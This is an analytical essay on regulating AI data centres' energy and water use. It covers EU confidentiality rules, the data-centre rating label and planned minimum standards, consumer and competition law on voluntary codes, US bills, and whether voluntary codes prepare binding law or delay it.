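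The security argument is strong for bandwidth and detailed traffic figures but much weaker for yearly totals of water and electricity, which most outsiders want. The commercial argument has some force, because a rival could use a site's yearly electricity use to work out how busy it is. But rivals can already learn a good deal from planning applications and grid connections, and Microsoft itself now publishes energy and water use by metropolitan area.

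In response to the April reports, Microsoft said it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not comment. An EU official said the Commission had received many comments and adopted a text that reflected them. Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers, notes that the Commission rejected other changes that both Microsoft and DigitalEurope had proposed.

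According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission privately worries that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. Yet most eligible data centres failed to report even with secrecy guaranteed, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data it received reliable. Since reporting is a legal duty, fining operators that don't report would be a more direct remedy than promising them secrecy.

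Residents need figures for the site near them, because a national total doesn't show how much water one building takes from a town's supply. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) filed requests in all 27 EU countries for figures such as total energy use, drinking-water use and waste heat. Companies sometimes resist disclosure for reasons largely unrelated to security or competition. Onitiu and colleagues cite a Guardian report from October 2025 on a leaked document in which Amazon considered how to keep its data centres' full water use secret. Amazon called the document obsolete.

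The clause may also be unlawful. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty the EU has joined, gives the public a right to environmental information. Officials can withhold some of it to protect legitimate commercial interests, but they must weigh those interests against the public's. The EU's highest court has ruled that they must do this case by case. The committee that oversees the treaty criticised Slovakia for declaring whole categories of nuclear information secret in advance, which is close to what Article 5 does. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules.

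Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that EU law puts the public interest ahead of commercial interests for information on emissions. Lawyers could argue about whether a data centre's electricity use counts as information on emissions, since the power station emits the carbon. Exhaust from the data centre's own gas or diesel generators would be a much clearer case.

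Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May to delete the clause. In September, Lighthouse Reports took the matter to the treaty's compliance committee. The committee can find a breach but can't fine anyone, and it has already found the EU in breach of other parts of the treaty five times.

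### Between secrecy and full publication

The new EU rating scheme is one compromise. A draft described by the law firm Philip Lee would make the information on a data centre's label public and keep everything else confidential. The European Commission says the scheme will make sites in the same region easier to compare. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of the real figures.

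A company could instead disclose its figures only to an auditor, who then tells the public whether the company met its target. This suits the most sensitive figures, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor, so the company must neither choose nor pay the auditor.

In a shared data center, the landlord has to report figures that only its tenants know. Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024) notes that EU rules let landlords collect those figures anonymously. A code could use the same method, but the anonymity would hide which tenants were developers that had signed the code.

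A code could combine these approaches according to who needs each figure. Companies would publish each site's yearly electricity and water use, but give the number of requests and data on individual training runs only to the auditor. They would not have to report bandwidth. They could include military and other secret sites only in their company totals. This would address most of Microsoft's security concerns and still give residents and researchers the figures they need.

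### When a broken promise breaks the law

Consumer law may apply to a voluntary promise once a company advertises it. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used Section 5 against technology companies that broke voluntary promises about privacy.

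In 2011 Google settled FTC charges over Buzz, its social network. One charge was that Google had not followed Safe Harbor, a voluntary data-protection framework that it claimed to follow. Google paid nothing then but accepted a binding order. The next year it paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had broken the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a similar charge. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company usually faces heavy penalties only if it breaks a promise and then violates the order that follows.

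Climate targets are harder to enforce this way because they concern the future. A company that misses a target hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, unless it had no reasonable basis for the promise or kept advertising it after learning it would fail. New York's attorney general made that kind of case against the American arm of JBS, a meat company that had promised net-zero emissions by 2040. JBS settled in 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to describe net zero as a goal rather than a commitment, which made its advertising more honest but did nothing to reduce its emissions.

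The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans companies from falsely claiming to have signed a code. Breaking a code that a company says it follows can also count as misleading consumers, if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach would affect what they buy. The Antalya pledge and the Pact's current text are almost certainly too loosely worded to meet that test, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep codes vague.

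A newer directive, which has applied since 27 September 2026, pushes the other way. It amends the 2005 rules in four ways that matter for AI:

- A company can't advertise a future environmental goal to consumers without a detailed, realistic and public plan, with measurable targets and dates. An independent expert has to check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.
- It can't call a product carbon neutral on the strength of offsets.
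- It can't make a general claim such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless it can show excellent environmental performance.
- It can't display a sustainability label unless a public authority created it or a certification scheme backs it. The scheme must have independent monitoring and must withdraw the label from companies that don't comply.

A code whose logo appeared in a chatbot's advertising in Europe would therefore need outside checks and a working procedure for removing the logo. Most of the codes discussed so far have lacked one or the other. In coordinated cases that affect several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's turnover in those countries.

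But the directive covers only marketing to consumers, so it generally doesn't apply to a cloud contract between two businesses or a sustainability report written for investors. A developer can also avoid it by saying nothing about the environment.

No court seems to have ruled on a claim about an AI model's energy use or emissions. The closest cases concern Apple, which advertised some of its watches as carbon neutral. Buyers in the United States sued Apple in 2025 over offset projects in Kenya and China. In August 2025 a Frankfurt court banned the carbon-neutral claim in a case brought by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group. Apple had relied partly on eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but the leases on 75% of the land were due to expire in 2029, and the court held that consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored for much longer. An AI developer that offset its emissions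 with short-lived forestry credits could face the same objection.

### What rivals may agree

Competition law limits what companies can agree to in a code. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust systems. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The systems spray a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. All three companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each then knew that the others would not compete by offering cleaner cars.

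An AI code would run the same risk if rivals agreed that none of them would beat a certain PUE, or that none would publish its energy use per request. A shared minimum is much safer. The Commission's 2023 guidelines say that an agreement on a sustainability standard is unlikely to restrict competition if it meets these conditions:

- every interested competitor can take part in writing the standard;
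- nobody has to adopt it;
- signatories are free to go further;
- companies share no more sensitive information than the standard requires;
- companies that didn't help write it can still use it on equal terms;
- it doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality or choice, or else the signatories hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

The largest cloud companies together have far more than 20% of their market, so they would have to show that the standard had little effect on prices and quality. Promises to publish meter readings or buy clean power could probably pass. An agreement to cap total computing would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. The companies would probably need to prove that the benefits to those customers outweighed the harm. An independent auditor also helps, since it can collect each company's confidential figures without showing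 them to the others.

American companies could also reasonably worry that a joint climate promise would lead to a competition investigation. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened one into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to follow stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the case the next year without taking action.

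## Does a voluntary code prepare binding law or delay it?

The EU started its voluntary code for data centres in 2008 but didn't pass a law requiring them to report their energy use until 2023. Critics can blame the code for the 15-year gap, while defenders can reply that the law used measurements the industry had already tried out.

The gap between a voluntary code and binding law is, by itself, weak evidence that the code delayed the law. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that data centres' worldwide electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, because efficiency improved almost as fast as demand grew. Legislators therefore had little reason to hurry, with or without a code. They have more reason now, because data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh in 2024 and the IEA expects 114 TWh by 2030, according to *EU eyes tighter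 control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### The EU's path from reporting to minimum standards

| Step | What operators have to do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Send yearly energy and water figures to an EU database | Since 2024 |
| Rating | Accept a public label for each site | First labels in 2027 |
| Minimum standards | Perform better than a legal limit | Proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027 |

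Like the reporting duty, the rating scheme applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Linklaters describes a July 2026 draft under which smaller sites and sites under construction could join voluntarily, while sites supporting defence and civil protection would be exempt. Each site would get one grade from A to G for PUE and another for WUE. The label would also show the site's energy sources, contribution to new energy capacity, grid flexibility and readiness to reuse waste heat, but would not grade them.

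In the class table of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, a PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A and anything above 1.90 earns a G. The corresponding limits for water are 0.10 and 1.00 litres per kilowatt-hour. The EU's average PUE of 1.36 would just miss a C.

A small change in definition can move a site from one class to another. The July draft measures computing energy at the server rack instead of at the power distribution unit. Suppose a site uses 134 GWh in total, of which 100 GWh passes through the distribution units and 98 GWh reaches the racks. Its PUE is 1.34 (class C) under the old method and 1.37 (class D) under the new one. Linklaters expects the change to improve reported values, but in this example it makes the value worse.

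The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026. It then went to the European Parliament and the Council for two months of scrutiny, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. That period would have ended around 21 November unless either institution asked for more time.

The label is binding in that operators can't refuse it, but a site with two Gs can keep running as before. The EU database will generate the first labels from figures that operators report themselves, a weakness that critics also find in voluntary codes. Linklaters notes that the Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and could then add partial auditing.

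Many operators also ignore the duty to report. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites a Commission official who said only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so this year. In the earlier round, about 770 data centres did report, 36% of those eligible, so somebody may have confused the two figures. Either way, at least half missed a legal deadline.

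The minimum standards are the first step that could force a data centre to change. The European Commission is consulting on them until 14 December 2026 and plans to publish its proposal in the second quarter of 2027. A 24-month study to support the proposal began in early 2026 and should finish well after that, so officials will have to rely on interim results or postpone the proposal. Parliament and the Council must then agree on the law, which often takes a year and a half or more, so the standards may not bind anyone before 2029.

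Data-centre capacity in the EU was about 12 gigawatts in 2025 and should reach 28 by 2030, according to the European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026). If capacity grows by the same amount every year, each year of delay allows another 3.2 gigawatts, over a quarter of the 2025 total, to open without an EU minimum standard.

A dispute over nuclear power, not a voluntary code, caused the most recent delay to the label. *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that the dispute held up the label in June 2026. The July draft settled it by giving nuclear energy its own indicators alongside those for renewables.

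### How much of the law came from voluntary schemes

The EU's reporting rules use four ratios: power usage effectiveness (PUE), water usage effectiveness (WUE), the share of energy that is renewable, and the share that is reused as heat. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, began promoting PUE in 2007 and WUE a few years later. Companies had therefore used PUE and WUE, the two measures graded by the EU's proposed sustainability label, for over a decade before anyone had to report them. The Commission could build the label on data that operators already report, and it told them this would add no burden, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026).

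The planned minimum standards may borrow the industry's numbers too. Mereu gives thresholds that closely resemble those of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, although they are only under consultation and could change:

| | Industry's Pact | Reported minimum standards |
|---|---|---|
| PUE, new sites | 1.3 in cool climates, 1.4 in warm ones | Below 1.3 by design, below 1.4 within three years of operation |
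| PUE, existing sites | 1.3 or 1.4 by the start of 2030 | Below 1.5 by 2030 |
| Water | 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, multiplied by local factors | 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030 |
| Clean energy | 100% by the end of 2030 | 100% renewable by 2030 |

The resemblance is the best evidence so far that a voluntary scheme can prepare the way for law. It doesn't prove that officials copied the Pact, since both may have drawn on the same engineering advice. But the industry had already said publicly that these levels were achievable, so it will find it hard to call them impossible now.

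For existing sites, the reported legal limit is looser than the industry's promise. A site with a PUE of 1.5 uses 7% more electricity than one at 1.4 for the same computing, and 15% more than one at 1.3. This is defensible because a minimum standard is meant to catch the worst sites, including those whose owners never promised anything. The law could be far stricter on water. The Pact allows 2 litres of drinking water per kilowatt-hour in a cool area with little water stress, which is five times the reported legal limit.

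When regulators adopt numbers from a voluntary code, they also adopt its flaws. The Pact lets companies match their electricity use with clean energy over a whole year, and Mereu, citing EUobserver, warns that the new label allows the same. The July draft includes a stricter indicator for new clean capacity that requires matching over time, but lists it separately, so the label still shows the easier figure. If the minimum standards also accept yearly certificates, a "100% renewable" claim will be as weak in law as it was in the Pact.

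A code's managers can correct a bad metric at the next annual update, whereas after 2028 the Commission has to review the rating scheme only every three years. That is a reason to test metrics in a voluntary code first, provided someone studies the results before legislators adopt the metrics.

### The EU's draft voluntary agreement

While it prepares these standards, the Commission is writing a voluntary agreement. In its June roadmap, it promised a "model tripartite agreement" between data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities, which countries and regions could adapt. On 26 November, Euronews reported on a leaked draft, probably of this agreement. The draft would not require companies to make new green commitments. The Commission planned to publish the model in the second half of 2026, but no final text seems to have appeared by early December.

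The roadmap lists subjects the model could cover without saying who would promise what, but most of them point to an obvious party:

- **Operators** would give grid planners better information about their projects, buy power from new clean generation, adjust their demand when the grid is short of power, make waste heat available and improve their energy performance.
- **Grid and energy companies** would make connection requests more transparent and offer earlier connections to flexible sites.
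- **Public authorities** would help projects find suitable sites and stop speculative requests from blocking the queue.

Jones Day's *EU data center rules combine expansion incentives with new energy obligations* (2026) suggests that operators who take part early may get favourable grid access and policy treatment. Faster connection is a valuable reward, so the strength of the final wording matters. If operators only have to "explore" waste-heat reuse, one could get power two years earlier without committing to reuse any heat.

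Industry support is already in place. When the Commission published the roadmap in June, 14 European associations signed a declaration of intent and six companies signed a declaration of support (EU Reporter, 2026). EUDCA, a founder of the Pact, described the aim as unlocking the required capacity "through voluntary actions". In August the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said the Commission was working with the energy and digital industries on the model (MLex, 2026).

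The agreement is faster than a law because officials can start using it without a vote in Parliament. It could also be stronger than a pledge, since a local agreement can be a contract between a named operator, a grid company and a town, with penalties for each broken promise. Grid connections also need cooperation that a minimum PUE requirement can't provide.

The timing is also a concern. If the model comes out around the end of 2026, operators will have it a few months before the Commission proposes minimum standards, and can argue that legislators should wait to see whether it works. The roadmap already leaves room for such a delay, because it says the Commission will consider a law on integrating data centres into the energy system "if necessary" without setting a date for the decision or defining what would make a law necessary. Plans for the minimum standards have also changed. In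 February, *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels* (de Briant, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to set minimum targets for energy, water, waste heat and renewables. By June the roadmap promised only a "needs assessment" by 2027, and in September the Commission was again planning a proposal.

### American bills, pauses and the November elections

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's reporting duty. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Senator Ed Markey and others introduced in February 2024, would have made voluntary reporting a first stage. The EPA would have studied AI's environmental impact. NIST, the federal standards agency, would have brought together companies and researchers to work out how to measure that impact, then set up a system for developers and operators to report it voluntarily. Within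 four years of enactment, the agencies would have reported to Congress with recommendations. Congress did not pass the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

Companies with good figures have the most reason to report, so voluntary reporting would have given Congress a sample that made the industry look cleaner than it is. Requiring reports while leaving any reduction in environmental impact voluntary would have avoided this and given legislators the kind of evidence that the Toxics Release Inventory provided on chemicals.

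States have moved faster, mostly on cost. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires regulators to put large data centres in a separate class of electricity customers, so that they pay the costs they cause. A 2023 California law requires companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to report their emissions, starting with those from their own operations and purchased energy and adding those from their supply chains a year later. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued to stop it. The supply-chain requirement matters most for developers that rent computing, because emissions from a rented data centre usually count as supply-chain emissions. The law would produce a total for each company but no figures for individual sites.

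In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use. He was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without understanding their full effect on businesses and their customers. Declining to collect information because too little is known is somewhat circular, although his concern was the cost of reporting, not the amount of water.

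Some local governments have stopped construction, as New York State has. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported. A pause and a voluntary code both give officials time to write rules, but construction continues under a code, while a pause prevents new approvals. However, a pause stops efficient projects along with wasteful ones, and developers can move to a place with a dirtier grid.

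Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. President Trump can veto any bill, and an override takes two thirds of both houses, so a strict federal limit on AI's emissions remains unlikely before 2029. The threat of disclosure has grown more than the threat of regulation, because a congressional committee can demand documents about a company's electricity and water use without the president's signature.

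Lyon and Maxwell's pre-emption model suggests that companies will focus their voluntary efforts where a costly law is likely. In the United States, such a law is likely to concern household bills, local water supplies or permission to build. A law on carbon emissions is much less likely, and more Democrats in Congress would change that only slightly while Trump is president.

### The case for law, the case against, and the case for a trial

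Thomas Le Goff suggested a code of conduct to the French government in early 2024. His emphasis had changed by October 2025, when he argued in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that Europe's mostly voluntary provisions can't correct a market failure. When a developer's electricity use harms the climate or a town's water supply, other people bear most of that harm. If the rules are optional, companies can keep putting performance first, and any that don't may lose customers to competitors.

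Yet several of the gaps Le Goff identifies are in binding law. The AI Act requires developers to document the computing used to develop a model but largely neglects inference. Environmental assessments cover new buildings one at a time, so they miss existing sites and the combined effect of many projects. Le Goff argues that an EU directive on sustainability reporting imposes no sanctions. The EU postponed another directive, on supply chains. The paper therefore makes a better case for properly enforced rules specific to AI than for preferring law to codes in general. Le Goff also credits public pressure with persuading Google and Mistral to publish assessments of their models without a law requiring it.

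The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Le Goff cites, has taken the argument further. In *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), Ebert, Alder, Herbrich and Hacker propose extending reporting duties to inference and eventually going beyond transparency. Hacker's *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024) considers capping consumption and bringing AI into the EU's emissions trading system. It also includes co-regulation, in which a law sets the goal and industry helps write the detailed rules, so even a strong advocate of binding law sees a use for something like a code.

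Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, want independent verification and public, standardised figures to replace self-reporting. They would also require developers to assess environmental risks before releasing a model. Their strongest point is that AI's indirect effects, such as helping oil companies extract more oil, don't show up in data centres' meter readings. But a developer might well complete an assessment and release the model anyway. The report is based on a literature review and six interviews, and they did not test whether compulsory assessments would reduce the harm.

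The technology trade association CCIA objects mainly to how the rating scheme works. According to its *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), the same criteria apply in Finland and southern Spain. A document accompanying the label puts a site's PUE in the context of local weather, but the grade itself is not adjusted for it. The objection is sound if the label is meant to show how well an operator runs a site, but weaker if it is meant to show how much electricity the site wastes, because the grid has to supply that electricity whatever the climate.

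CCIA also warns, correctly, that operators may have to use more energy to get a better water grade. A site with Google's worldwide averages would probably get an A for energy and a G for water. But two separate grades let a buyer see how a site performs on each. The objection would become much more serious if the 2028 review combined them into a single score.

CCIA's complaint about clean energy is less convincing. It says the scheme's new low-emission measure leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge. EU law generally counts geothermal energy as renewable, so its omission would matter only if the measure uses a narrower definition. A battery only stores electricity generated earlier, so counting its discharge as clean regardless of the source would be a mistake.

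Opponents of new law can make a broader argument that a special carbon limit for AI would mostly move emissions around, because the EU's trading system already caps emissions from power stations. While the cap holds, a data centre that uses more electricity raises the price of permits but not total emissions. The argument is strong for carbon in Europe, but it does not apply to water, local grids or models trained in countries without a cap.

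A compromise is to treat a code as a trial with an end date. Legislators would learn which metrics work and what compliance costs, while companies started making improvements. Le Goff's 2024 contribution tended toward this approach but set no end date. The main risk is that companies will behave strategically. If they expect officials to set the legal limit at the average PUE they report, each has a reason to postpone improvements until the trial ends. Officials can weaken this incentive by announcing the limit early, or by basing it on the best sites instead of the average.

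A trial of a voluntary code must also have a fixed end date. The safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 last only until regulation replaces them, so a trial on those terms would never end if no regulation came.

### Telling preparation from delay

A code that prepares for law needs a review date, a legal fallback and published data. Few of the instruments discussed so far have all three:

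| Instrument | Review date | What follows if it fails | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre code | Yearly updates to its practices, none for the code as a whole | Nothing specified | No figures for individual sites |
| Antalya pledge | Yearly stocktakes through 2030 | Nothing specified | None required |
| EU draft agreement | None in the roadmap | A law "if necessary" | Not specified in the roadmap |
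| US bill of 2024 | Report to Congress within four years | Recommendations only | Depends on who chooses to report |
| EU rating scheme (binding) | End of 2028, then every three years | Minimum standards planned separately | Labels for each site |

A review date achieves little unless someone decides in advance what would count as failure. The four Antalya stocktakes have dates, but signatories could hold them all without having to conclude that the pledge had failed. A usable test might be whether operators representing 90% of the sector's electricity use have published their meter readings by June 2028.

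The fallback is harder to guarantee, because the Commission can propose a law but can't be sure that Parliament and the Council will pass it. A safer method is to pass the law first and exempt companies for as long as they keep their promises, as Denmark did with its carbon tax. The EU could adopt minimum standards for data centres and let participants in a tripartite agreement meet them a year or two later if they publish more than the law requires.

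Published data matter most, because without them nobody outside the industry can judge whether the review should lead to a law. They are also the easiest of the three to obtain. Operators already have to send their yearly totals to the EU database, so the Commission could use the tripartite agreement to ask participants to waive confidentiality for those figures. The final text of the agreement will show whether the Commission included this request.
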